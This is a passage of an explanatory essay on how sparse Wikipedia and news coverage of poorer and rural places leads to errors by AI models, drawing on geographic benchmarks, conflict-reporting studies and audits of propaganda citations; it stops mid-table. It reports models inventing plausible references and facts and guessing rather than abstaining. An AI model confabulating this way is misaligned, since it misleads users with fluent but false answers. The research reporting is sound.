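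Language explained much of the difference in who edits. People in Algeria made 75% of the edits about their country in the Arabic edition and 39% in the French one. Across the data, the odds that an edit was local were nearly six times higher when the edition was in a language native to the country. Outsiders are therefore likely to have written an English article about a village where nobody speaks English.

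However, a shared language is not enough to produce local editors. The researchers estimated that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 13% of the world's French speakers, but its people made almost no edits to French Wikipedia. Limited internet access is part of the reason. Each doubling of a country's broadband users was associated with 12% higher odds that an edit was local.

Outsiders can still cite local sources if they can find them. In the Arabic edition, Iranians made only 9% of the edits about Iran, but Iranian publishers supplied 73% of the sources. Only 9% of the sources about Iraq, an Arabic-speaking country, were local. The best predictor of a country's share of local sources was the number of academic journal articles it published. A doubling of that number was associated with 41% higher odds that a source was local.

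In Sen and colleagues' data, the number of journals in a country predicted the results better than the number of newspapers. They take the link with journals as a sign that strong local media matter, but it is better evidence about universities and scholarly publishing than about the district newspaper that might have covered the village.

"Local" in this study also means only "from the same country", so an official in the capital counts as local to a village a thousand kilometres away, even if the official works for the army that issued the figure of 12. The researchers warn against treating local sources as better by definition, and point out that an article about North Korea with only North Korean sources would not be a good one.

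Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Not at Home on the Range*, studied counties in the United States and prefectures in China. In the most rural American counties, editors who specialised in the area had written less than 5% of the text of Wikipedia's articles about local places, compared with more than 37% in urban counties. Part of the reason is that a rural county has many towns, rivers and roads to describe and few residents to describe them. Wikipedia's editors also rated rural articles lower than urban ones.

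### Articles that software writes

Software writes some of the text in articles about places with few local editors. In the typical rural American county, Johnson and colleagues attributed more than 23% of the text to bots or to editors using tools that add text in bulk, compared with 4.5% in urban counties. Much of this text comes from the census. The article on Clayton, Missouri, for example, had a bot-written sentence giving the number of people, households and families in the town in 2010.

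Such sentences are usually accurate, and without them some places would have no article at all. But a model that learns from thousands of them mostly learns how an article about a small town sounds, because only the numbers change from one to the next. It may then be able to write a convincing paragraph about a town without having learned anything specific about it.

Machine translation can do more damage because it can introduce false statements. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr, a German, took over managing the Greenlandic edition, he first deleted almost everything in it. One article had given Canada a population of 41. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition in Inuktitut,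 an Indigenous language of Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

Translation software can help editors add content without lowering quality. In January 2019, Wikipedia's tool for translating articles between editions gained a much better version of Google Translate. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) estimates the effect from differences in when and where the new version became available across more than 100 language communities. It found that editors produced 139% more translated content, with no loss of quality or readership.

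The largest editions gained over ten times as much as the smallest, and sub-Saharan Africa gained very little. This may explain why Zhu and Walker's results look so much better than the volunteers' estimates. Large editions produced most of the new articles, and they have people who can correct a rough draft. In an edition with three active editors, a bad translation may stay up for years.

Even a perfect translation depends on the original article for its facts. English was the source for 68% of translations before the change and 81% after it. If editors translate the English article on the village into ten languages, the army's figure of 12 appears in ten more editions, and a user who checks one of them may take the repeated figure as confirmation.

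Poor translations also become training text. For a language with little other text online, Wikipedia may be much of what a model can learn from. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, expects the faults of these editions to show up in AI models for the same languages. People could then use those models to write more articles.

### How a model loses a rare fact

A model stores what it learns in its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The training text contains far more facts than the model can store separately, so the stored facts overlap and interfere with one another. Repetition helps a fact withstand this interference, so a model can usually recall a fact that appeared thousands of times in the training text but may not recall one that appeared twice. Larger models have more parameters, so they can recall rarer facts.

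A model can still answer when it has lost a fact, because its basic task is to continue the text. Suppose it was trained on one report about the village and retained nothing from it. It was also trained on thousands of reports about attacks on villages, so it can produce a death toll of a believable size, a likely month and a likely culprit. These guesses may be as fluent as a well-remembered fact.

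Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested how far this depends on the amount of published material. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated system checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and another model judged whether it was relevant. Together these gave a score, with 1 for a perfect reference. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the scores roughly followed this formula:

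score = σ(1.48 × log P + 0.46 × log S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and the logarithms are to base 10. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives about 0.81 for climate change and 0.35 for rural school dropout. It also implies that a model must be about twice as large to get the same score on a topic with a tenth as many published works.

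Model size and topic coverage explained about 60% of the variation in scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, a rarely covered topic. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout.

The mistakes also changed as recall got worse. Middling models often named a real paper but got the year, journal or an author wrong. The weakest models filled in a template. One used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic. Another gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same 1971 book with different years. Similarly, a model asked about a thinly covered village might give a real attack the wrong date, or it might invent one from typical details.

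References are easier to check than local events and may be unusually common in training text, so the formula's numbers won't apply to villages. The researchers had no access to the models' training text, so they used the number of published works as a stand-in. They also could not vary how often a topic appeared in that text, so their results show a correlation but don't establish the cause.

### Differences between countries

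If rarely repeated facts are the ones that models lose, models should do worse on poorer countries, which have fewer editors and publishers. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, found this in models from 2023. They asked 20 models for 11 national statistics, such as population and unemployment, for about 200 countries, and compared the answers with the World Bank's figures:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

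If the World Bank's figure for a country's population is 8 million and a model's answer is 10 million, the error is the difference of 2 million divided by 10 million, or 0.2. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa, almost one and a half times as high.

The World Bank publishes these statistics for nearly every country, so a lack of published figures can't explain the gap. More likely, other websites repeat the figures for the United States far more often than those for Chad, although Moayeri and colleagues could not test this. In the one model they ran both with and without web search, searching cut the average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. Web search can therefore make up for poor recall when a fact is published in a well-known place.

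The gaps are larger for news events. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 23,000 questions about events between 2015 and April 2025 in 22 countries and the world as a whole. A model wrote the questions from the sources, usually news articles, cited in Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events in each country. Nine models then answered the questions from memory.

The models scored at least 20 percentage points lower on 12 of the 22 countries than on the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was among the worst cases. Some of the events were too recent for the models to have learned about them, but when everything after 2022 was left out, nine countries were still at least 20 points behind and the largest gap was 40 points.

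For the events before 2023, accuracy rose with a country's GDP. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that ranking countries by GDP and by accuracy gave the same order. The correlation with population was only 0.15, so a large population does little to raise accuracy if few people write things that end up in training data.

In 10 of the 16 countries where English is not the main language, asking in the country's own language changed accuracy by less than 3 points on average. But accuracy fell sharply in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea). A resident of a place with little coverage may therefore get a worse answer than a foreigner who asks the same question in English.

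More recent work suggests that the gap has not closed. *ListQA* (October 2026), a test whose answers are lists, groups its questions by the continent their source Wikipedia content covers. It reports that models of every family and size did worst on Africa and Asia. North America made up 78% of the questions, so a developer could raise a model's overall score considerably without improving its answers about Africa.

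The pattern also appears in models' predictions of public opinion. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found smaller errors for countries with more internet users and higher GDP per head, but neither factor explained more than about a quarter of the variation in any model's errors.

### Small places in a well-covered country

National averages hide differences within a country. The United States does well in the tests above, but it also has places that few outsiders write about. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. About 6,100 questions came from the census and other official statistics, 4,700 from local newspapers and 4,000 from local Reddit forums.

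The Reddit questions are unusual because their answers come from local residents' posts. The researchers had a model write a question only if a discussion contained a checkable fact, or if several users clearly agreed. One sample question asked which fungus linked to bird droppings had caused a health concern in Honolulu. Residents' posts can therefore answer some questions, but the method deliberately excludes anything that residents dispute.

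Models answered at most 56.8% of the news and Reddit questions correctly. They did far worse on statistics, where an answer had to be within 2% of the official figure and the best model got 15.5% right. Size didn't seem to help. Alibaba's Qwen model with 235 billion parameters got 27.3% of the news and Reddit questions right, while its 14-billion-parameter version got 27.5%. This seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' formula. But a larger model can't learn a fact that was never in its training text, and much of what a county newspaper prints may be missing from that text.

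*Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) compared models' performance on urban and rural areas, using more than 12,000 questions drawn from news and social media. Models did better on cities than on rural areas when the questions came from news, but worse when they came from social media. The researchers attribute the worse result to slang and more complicated conversations. Overall, models did better on questions from social media than on those from news. A model might therefore handle a rural place with few newspaper articles fairly well if its residents post online.

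This is somewhat encouraging for the village's residents, but the comparison comes from the United States and is probably too optimistic for villages elsewhere. All the questions were in English, and American counties have official statistics, elections and often a forum of their own. Rural counties with little online activity were also underrepresented in the data.

### Missing facts and false ones

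The immediate effect of thin coverage is missing facts, not errors. If Wikipedia has no article about a village, it contains no false statement about it, and a two-sentence article with the census population may be entirely correct. Graham's maps measure how much has been written, and the localness studies measure who wrote it, but neither measures accuracy. When a fact is missing, whether a user receives a false answer depends on whether the model abstains or guesses.

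The studies treat abstention differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *TiEBe* counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that said it did not know who won a Congolese election lost as many points as one that invented a winner, so part of the 41-point gap may consist of refusals. *WorldBench* left out replies without a usable number, so its gap between regions comes from wrong figures. It shows that at least the models of 2023 made larger mistakes about poorer countries when they did answer.

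A small model may refuse to answer most questions. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B, a Meta model, gave a factual response to only 11.4% of queries. Refusals were especially common for countries in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and for island countries in Oceania. The audit did not check whether the factual responses were true, so the 11.4% measures only how often the model answered.

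*LocalBench* reports how often each model answered and how often it was right, and the difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 each got 6.2% of the statistical questions right, but GPT-4o answered only 39.8% of them, while GPT-4.1 answered them all. GPT-4o therefore gave wrong answers to about 34% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 to about 94%. The two would score the same on a test that counted only correct answers, although a user would be much better off with GPT-4o.

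The same subtraction shows what web search did to answers on the news and Reddit questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 from memory | 47.0% | 53.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 57.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 34.9% | 8.3% |

With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a few more right answers and many fewer wrong ones, mainly because it sometimes declined to answer. GPT-4.1 became less accurate with search, even though it also declined more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 4.3 points over the same model without search. Gao and colleagues report a 13.6-point improvement, but that appears to compare it with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

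These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably search better, but part of the difficulty comes from how the sources are published. The World Bank puts its figures in one database that every search engine can find, whereas a county's news is scattered across small sites that search engines index poorly. A search about a little-known district may also return pages about a better-known place with the same name.

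Wikipedia's share of the error is also uncertain. Rich countries tend to have more newspapers, universities, internet users and Wikipedia editors, and none of the country studies separates their effects. Adding a hundred good articles about a district would probably help a model answer questions about it, especially if the model can search, but these studies don't show how much.

The way researchers choose questions probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Almeida and colleagues found 4,466 events for the United Kingdom on Wikipedia's year pages, 185 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 65 for Papua New Guinea. The Congolese events are probably the most prominent ones, such as elections and epidemics, while the longer British list has room for minor news. The small numbers also make the results for single countries imprecise. Only 31 of the English questions about the Democratic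 Republic of the Congo concern events before 2023, so each one is worth about three percentage points.

The attack on the village would probably not have made the list. Even if it had, the model writing the questions had instructions to avoid facts that were still changing, such as an event's current death toll. Every test described here needs a published answer to grade against, so nobody knows how often models are wrong about the places with the least coverage.

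## Places that international news rarely reports

Many violent attacks never appear in an international news report. Political scientists have studied this gap because they often use news reports to count violent events. In a few countries, they can check those counts against fuller records.

### From an event to a report

Suppose gunmen attack a second village and kill two people. For the news to get out, a survivor usually has to reach someone by phone. If the village has no signal, or the government has cut the network, the news may get no further than the next market town. If the call gets through, someone still has to pass the news to a journalist who works for an international outlet. Those outlets have small bureaus, which can most easily cover events near the main political centres.

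Journalists may be unable to check a story. ACLED, a project that compiles data on political violence worldwide, reports that foreign media in Afghanistan lacked access to remote provinces and areas that insurgents controlled. It also reports that militants and state forces had intimidated and attacked journalists, who therefore avoided subjects such as violence against civilians. In such areas, the only available account may come from one of the warring sides, so an army's death toll is most likely to be the only figure reported in the places where it is hardest to check.

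Even when a journalist gets the story, an editor still has to want it. Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, interviewed journalists who had covered unrest for major outlets. The journalists heard about far more violence than those outlets reported. An attack that killed nobody was much less likely to become a story. In Burkina Faso, attacks that killed six or ten soldiers no longer made international headlines because they happened so often. News agencies paid more attention when a victim was American or Western, and one journalist said that the deaths of ten Iraqis were not enough for a story in the *New York Times*.

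Some events get pictures but no article. For a month in 2023, Shaver and colleagues followed the Associated Press's coverage plans, which included 65 protests and similar events. The agency planned to cover 25 of them with only photos or video. According to one interviewee, a camera crew may film a protest of 15 people, while a written story usually requires thousands of protesters. A model trained on news articles would learn about the smaller protests only from captions, if at all.

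The amount of coverage is also a poor guide to how much people are suffering. Shaver, Dantas and Kaur analysed about 25 million articles from leading news sites and found that how often the sites mentioned an international problem was only modestly related to how many people it killed or otherwise harmed.

### Checking the news against military records

Missing reports mislead readers least when they are missing at random. Suppose two districts each have 100 attacks in a year. If the press reports half of the attacks in each, both totals are too low, but readers can still see that the districts are equally violent. If it reports 60 attacks in a district with phone coverage and 20 in a district without, the first looks three times as violent as the second. Readers who have only the news reports can't correct for this, because the reports don't show how many attacks were missed in each district.

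Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared a military dataset of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with international news reports. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to appear in the news, and the result held up under different statistical checks.

He then asked whether mobile phone coverage itself leads to more violence, as some researchers had argued. Phone coverage seemed to increase insurgent attacks when he used news reports, but the effect disappeared when he used military records. Anyone relying on the press would have concluded that phones encourage insurgents, when phones had mainly helped the press find out about attacks.

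Most countries have no such military records, so Weidmann also proposed a test that needs only the news data. An attack that kills 20 people will probably make the news with or without phone coverage, while one that kills a single person may go unreported without it. If an apparent effect of phones on violence comes from better reporting, it should shrink as the attacks get deadlier. When Weidmann applied the test to an earlier study of phones and violence in Africa, the effect did shrink.

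Some evidence suggests that phones matter less than this. *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* examined violent events in Africa from 2008 to 2010 and found that access to communication networks improved reporting only very slightly. It measured how precisely each event's date was known, so it covered only events that someone had already reported. Phones could still make a large difference to whether an event is reported at all.

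When an attack does reach the international press, the basic facts are fairly reliable, though the location is less so. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Weidmann compared news and military accounts of 1,077 deadly clashes between the Taliban and coalition forces in 2008 and 2009. The two sources gave the same number of casualties in about half of the cases, and where they differed, the press figures were not consistently higher or lower. Only about half of the news-based records placed the event within 15 kilometres of where the military had logged it, and the errors were larger in thinly populated areas.

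This is moderately reassuring about press figures, but it doesn't settle a case like the village. Weidmann argued that the military had little reason to falsify total casualties in a database it did not intend to publish. That is reasonable, but the comparison can't detect deaths that the military missed. It also covers clashes between two armed groups, which differ from cases where residents dispute an army's count of dead civilians. A location error of 15 kilometres could easily put an attack in the wrong village.

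### Election violence in Malawi and Zambia

Election monitors, like armies, may be a source of fuller records. For *Systematic Measurement Error in Election Violence Data*, von Borzyskowski and Wahman (2019) surveyed domestic election monitors in Malawi and Zambia about violence in the places they had observed. They compared the answers with ACLED's dataset and the Social Conflict Analysis Database (SCAD), two widely used datasets that rely largely on news reports. The table gives the number of constituencies where each source recorded violence, out of 193 in Malawi (192 for the monitors) and 156 in Zambia.

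| | Election monitors | ACLED | SCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi, before the election | 42 | 7 | 2 |
| Malawi, after the election | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Zambia, before the election | 80 | 26 | 1 |
| Zambia, after the election | 14 | 14 | 1 |

Before the elections, the monitors reported violence in six times as many constituencies as ACLED did in Malawi, and three times as many in Zambia. After the Zambian election their totals were equal, but only six constituencies appeared in both sources, so the monitors missed some violence too.

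The datasets missed more violence in sparsely populated areas and outside the places where observers expected trouble. As with phones in Afghanistan, this uneven coverage could produce a false explanation. In ACLED's data, more urban constituencies seemed significantly more prone to violence, but the monitors' reports showed no clear relationship. A model that had learned from the same news might tell a user that Zambian election violence is mainly an urban problem.

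### When the gap depends on who did it

Under-reporting can also depend on who committed the violence. One journalist whom Shaver and colleagues interviewed was frustrated that international outlets in Colombia often paid much more attention to atrocities by guerrillas than to those by paramilitaries or government forces. In *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest*, Shaver compared news-based datasets with official records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. The gaps between the two depended on the perpetrator, the target, the weapon and the intensity of the violence. When Shaver and colleagues tried to reproduce published findings with news-based data instead of official records, most of the findings disappeared.

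Where a newspaper is based can affect which side of a conflict gets its attention. In *Filtering revolution*, Baum and Zhukov (2015) compared 213,406 articles on the 2011 Libyan uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, from 2,252 newspapers in 113 countries, with data on what had happened each day. Newspapers in non-democratic countries under-reported protests, largely ignored the government's atrocities and over-reported those of the rebels, while newspapers in democracies did the opposite.

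The 2011 conflict in Libya drew worldwide attention, so false or selective reports were comparatively easy to expose. Baum and Zhukov chose it partly for that reason, and they expect the same divide in less visible conflicts. Adding more countries' newspapers to a model's sources could help only if those newspapers omit different things. If every outlet that covers a small war comes from countries with similar governments, their agreement may reflect a shared bias.

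Local media can fill some of these gaps but have gaps of their own. Shaver and colleagues cite studies of Nigeria and Egypt in which local sources recorded many more events than international ones, but also evidence that local outlets may leave out violence against women or ethnic minorities. The researchers tried several ways of finding missing events, including paying journalists on the ground to log everything they heard about. Each method found events missing from the news-based datasets, often of a different kind from those already recorded.

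### Fact-checking claims from six regions

*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models judge news from poorly covered regions less accurately. The test used 600 short statements from 2017 to 2023, 100 each from Africa, Asia-Pacific, Europe, Latin America, the Middle East and North America. Half were false claims that the news agency AFP had debunked, and half were true statements from leading newspapers in each region. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 had to label each statement "true", "false" or "unclear", without explanation.

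From memory alone, all three models did worst on Africa. GPT-4o labelled 43% of the African statements correctly and 75% of the North American ones. Claude scored 66% and 97%, and Llama scored 67% and 96%. When the researchers supplied the article each statement came from, every model scored at least 97% in every region. That test was easy because AFP states outright in its articles that the claim is false, but it shows that the models could read reports about any region and that their difficulty was in knowing or finding the facts.

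In a third version of the test, the models could look things up on Wikipedia, and their accuracy fell. GPT-4o dropped to 33% overall and Claude to 49%, which Coelho and colleagues describe as worse than guessing. But they counted "unclear" as a wrong answer. Separating the two gives a different picture:

| Out of 600 statements | Right | Wrong | "Unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 390 | 26 | 184 |
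| GPT-4o with Wikipedia | 197 | 7 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet from memory | 509 | 42 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Wikipedia | 291 | 24 | 285 |
| Llama 3.3 from memory | 493 | 100 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 with Wikipedia | 481 | 95 | 24 |

All three models gave fewer wrong answers when they had access to Wikipedia. GPT-4o and Claude mostly searched for the event, failed to find it and labelled the statement "unclear". But they also gave this label to many true statements. GPT-4o gave it to 213 of the 300 true statements, although a leading newspaper had published each one.

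One of GPT-4o's searches shows how an encyclopedia can fail as a source for checking news. The model had to judge a claim that Vladimir Putin had criticised the lifestyle of rich Africans. It tried to open sections on controversies and racism in Putin's Wikipedia article, but neither existed. It then read from the section on his public image and labelled the claim false. The label was right, but a quotation's absence from a biography is weak evidence that the person never said it. The same reasoning would lead a model to label a report of a real attack false if Wikipedia didn't mention the attack. However, GPT-4o labelled only three true statements false when it had access to Wikipedia.

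Even with Wikipedia, GPT-4o labelled only 19% of the African statements correctly, compared with 52% of the North American ones. Coelho and colleagues group Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South and the other three regions as the Global North, and report that Wikipedia widened the gap in scores between the two groups. The gap doubled for Claude, from about 14 percentage points to 29, and grew by less than 3 points for Llama. It stayed at about 19 points for GPT-4o, but that was a larger proportion of a much lower score. Because these regional scores also count "unclear" as wrong, some of the gap may reflect the models' caution.

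The three models are now well out of date, and a current assistant would search news sites as well as Wikipedia. The statements are also an easier test than most local news would be, because AFP or a leading newspaper had noticed each of them.

### What local false news looks like

The textual patterns a model uses to judge whether a story is true may not carry over from one region to another. Mandava, P and Bhadra (2025), in *News about Global North considered Truthful!*, argue that false news in the Global South is mostly about local subjects. People who pay for false stories want to influence opinion, and paying an Indian outlet to smear a US presidential candidate would achieve little because its readers can't vote in US elections. True news isn't limited to local subjects, since Indian readers are interested in American elections.

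The researchers compared true and false articles from Indian datasets. "United States" appeared in 5.1% of the true articles and 1.2% of the false ones, and "Europe" appeared in 2.6% and 0.5%, respectively. Word counts from one country are weak evidence for a claim about the whole Global South, and the articles came from several collections that may differ in other ways.

In a practical test, the researchers trained an existing fake-news detector, a small program rather than a chatbot, on articles from the Global North and then ran it on the Indian articles. It passed 482 of 937 false articles as real and flagged 285 of 890 real articles as fake. When they trained it on Indian news and tested it on Northern news, it passed 847 of 937 false articles as real, probably because it had learned to treat American and European names as signs of truth.

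No one has shown that large language models make the same mistake. But if a developer used a detector like this to clean training data, it could easily miss a false rumour about an Indian district and might remove a third of the real news.

### Asking for today's news

A person who asks an assistant for the news without naming a place may hear little about their own country. In February 2026, BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for the day's news three times a day for six days, using software that made each request appear to come from one of 18 countries (*Using LLMs for News*). The United States featured heavily in the answers for every country, across 972 answers in total.

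The researchers scored each answer by the average distance between the user and the places it named, from 0 for entirely local news to 1 for the most distant. France scored 0.25 and Argentina 0.63. They interpret such differences as a bias towards the Global North, but geography must explain part of the gap. A story about Germany is close to a reader in Paris and far from one in Buenos Aires, so the same world news would give Argentina a higher score. India and Kenya also appeared often in the answers, while Britain and South Korea appeared less often than their internet use suggests.

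This audit counted the places mentioned in the answers but not the news outlets the answers drew on. Research on citations, described earlier, suggests that most of those outlets are American. An assistant could therefore mention Kenya often and still rely mainly on American outlets to describe it.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

When no reputable outlet has covered a subject, a search engine still returns whatever pages match the question. Researchers call such a subject a *data void*. Partisan or false pages can dominate the results because they have no competition. The void may be accidental, or someone may exploit it by publishing pages to fill it.

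The best-known operation of this sort is the Pravda network, several hundred websites that copy and machine-translate pro-Kremlin material for readers in more than 80 countries and regions. DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, published *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* in March 2025. Working with the Finnish company CheckFirst, it found 1,907 links to the network in 1,672 Wikipedia pages. The Russian edition had 922 of the links, the Ukrainian edition 580 and the English edition 133. Smaller editions also had some, including 28 in Bashkir and 25 in Tatar, both minority languages of Russia.

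An article can link to the network's sites without repeating propaganda. Many of the links in the Ukrainian edition were in articles about Russian military losses, a subject the Kremlin is unlikely to want to promote. But the sites also republish material from Russian state outlets under sanctions, so an editor can end up citing those outlets under another name.

DFRLab also ran what it called a simple test, asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about the network. None warned users away from the network's sites, even when they cited reports that had exposed it.

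### Why one test found 5% and another 57%

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. It suggested that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for them to learn from or find. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested that explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, 2025) and found that chatbots repeated the network's claims much less often.

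Researchers put 13 prompts based on known Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Each chatbot received every prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support a false claim. In about a third of the other 30, however, the chatbot presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

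All 34 citations came from ten narrow prompts, including some about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Three broader prompts, about claims that major outlets had already debunked, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, Pravda sites should have appeared across all kinds of questions. They conclude that data voids are the more likely cause.

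The evidence favours that conclusion, but three broad prompts are a small sample. The two explanations also overlap, because flooding the web would work best on subjects that nobody else has written about. The researchers think Pravda probably doesn't target such subjects, since its sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, but this copying can still fill gaps in coverage.

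A year later, *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reported a far higher number. It was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a policy advocacy institute in Washington, and calls on AI companies to rank state-aligned media lower. FDD staff asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and on Taiwan, and told them to cite their sources. Of the answers, 57% cited at least one source that FDD calls state-aligned propaganda.

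| | Alyukov and colleagues | FDD |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims | About 180 questions on three conflicts, about two thirds worded to favour one side |
| Sources counted | The Pravda network | Outlets FDD considers state-aligned, including Al Jazeera, Anadolu Agency and China Daily |
| What counted | Supporting a false claim (5%); citing a Pravda site (8%) | Citing at least one listed source (57%) |

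Most of the difference probably comes from how state-aligned sources are defined. Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, was the third most cited source in FDD's study, after Wikipedia and the US Congress's website, and appeared for 52% of the questions. FDD classes it as state-aligned because the Qatari government funds it, it has ties to the ruling family, and Qatar lacks press freedom. FDD exempts the BBC, which also has state funding, because it judges the BBC editorially independent. Baum and Zhukov, by contrast, described Al Jazeera as free from state censorship. Without Al Jazeera, the 57% would be considerably lower.

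FDD also didn't measure whether the answers were false. Its list includes embassies and foreign ministries, which are often the right source for a government's position. One of its neutral questions was about Russia's stated justifications for invading Ukraine, and a good answer might well cite the Russian government. In another case, ChatGPT's answer was that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza, and it linked to pages with figures of 70% and 81%. FDD calls this a serious factual divergence, but the 81% included areas under displacement orders, a broader category than military control.

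Some of FDD's findings don't depend on how one classifies Al Jazeera. Pravda or the Russian state agency TASS appeared in answers to 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine, which are questions an ordinary user might ask. This is a higher rate than Alyukov and colleagues found for Pravda alone. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in the war, Claude cited a Pravda site, although no Pravda site appeared in the first 100 Google results for the same question.

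The sources cited also varied with the method of access. FDD used the ordinary chat interfaces, then repeated questions through the interface for software developers, which many researchers use because it is faster. For neutral questions on Gaza, Al Jazeera's share fell from 70% to 45%, and citations of Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency fell from 14 to 2. Pravda appeared at about a fifth of its rate in the chat interfaces. Audits that rely on the developer interface may underestimate how often the public sees these sources.

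Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan are among the most heavily reported subjects, so a lack of coverage can't explain why state media appeared so often. FDD blames access, because many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI companies' software, while state outlets are usually free and open. FDD cites a finding that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages. A subject can therefore be a data void for an assistant even when good reporting exists. If a regional newspaper printed the residents' figure of 40 behind a paywall, and the national news agency published the army's figure of 12 for free, the assistant might find only the 12.

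## Edit wars and articles controlled by a few editors

Suppose a regional newspaper eventually publishes the residents' figure of 40 deaths. Wikipedia's editors then have a source for each number and can argue about which belongs in the first sentence. One editor changes 12 to "about 40", and another changes it back.

Anyone who opens an article during an edit war sees whichever version was saved last. Even after the war ends, the wording may be a compromise that both sides accepted or what one side wanted after the other gave up. A reader can't tell which from the article itself.

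### From reverts to topic bans

Undoing another editor's change is called a *revert*. Most reverts are routine removals of vandalism. To discourage edit wars, the English edition normally limits each editor to three reverts per article in 24 hours. Three editors who prefer the same version can therefore make nine reverts a day, while a lone opponent can make only three.

If the reverts continue, an administrator can block the editors involved or *protect* the page, which stops some or all people from editing it. Protection usually freezes whatever version the administrator finds and isn't meant as a judgment on the text. For a week, the article might give a death toll of 40 only because the lone editor saved last.

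When a talk-page dispute goes to a formal discussion, an uninvolved editor judges the result and closes the discussion. In 2024, after two months of debate, editors used this procedure to change the title of the article "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" to "Gaza genocide". According to the closing editor's reasons, published in the Jewish Journal, the new title had the most support "by a clear margin", and its supporters had generally relied on better sources. The closing editor found a "rough consensus" for the new title even though neither side had won agreement on which title the neutrality rules favoured. A formal discussion can therefore settle an article's wording while its editors still disagree about whether that wording is neutral.

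Some disputes reach the Arbitration Committee, which rules on editors' behavior but not on the content of articles. One of its main tools is the *topic ban*, which bars an editor from one subject but not from the rest of Wikipedia. In January 2025 the committee banned eight editors from articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, six of them regarded as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israeli.

The committee also sets special rules for whole subjects. Only accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits can edit articles on that conflict. This keeps out people who create accounts just to join a fight, but it also keeps out a resident of Gaza or southern Israel who signs up to correct one mistake about their town.

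### A measure of controversy

Because Wikipedia saves every version of every article, researchers can detect edit wars automatically. Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues (2013), in *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia*, used a score based on *mutual reverts*, in which two editors have each reverted the other:

M = E × Σ min(N₁, N₂)

For each such pair, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of edits the two people have made to the article. The researchers use the smaller number, because a fight between two experienced editors is a better sign of real controversy than one between a regular and a newcomer. They add up these smaller numbers for every pair except the one with the highest, so that a personal quarrel doesn't inflate the score. Then they multiply the sum by E, a number of editors.

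In an invented version of the village article, Ana and Dov want the figure of 12, while Ben and Chloe want 40. Three pairs have reverted each other:

| Pair | Edits to the article | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 60 and 45 | 45 |
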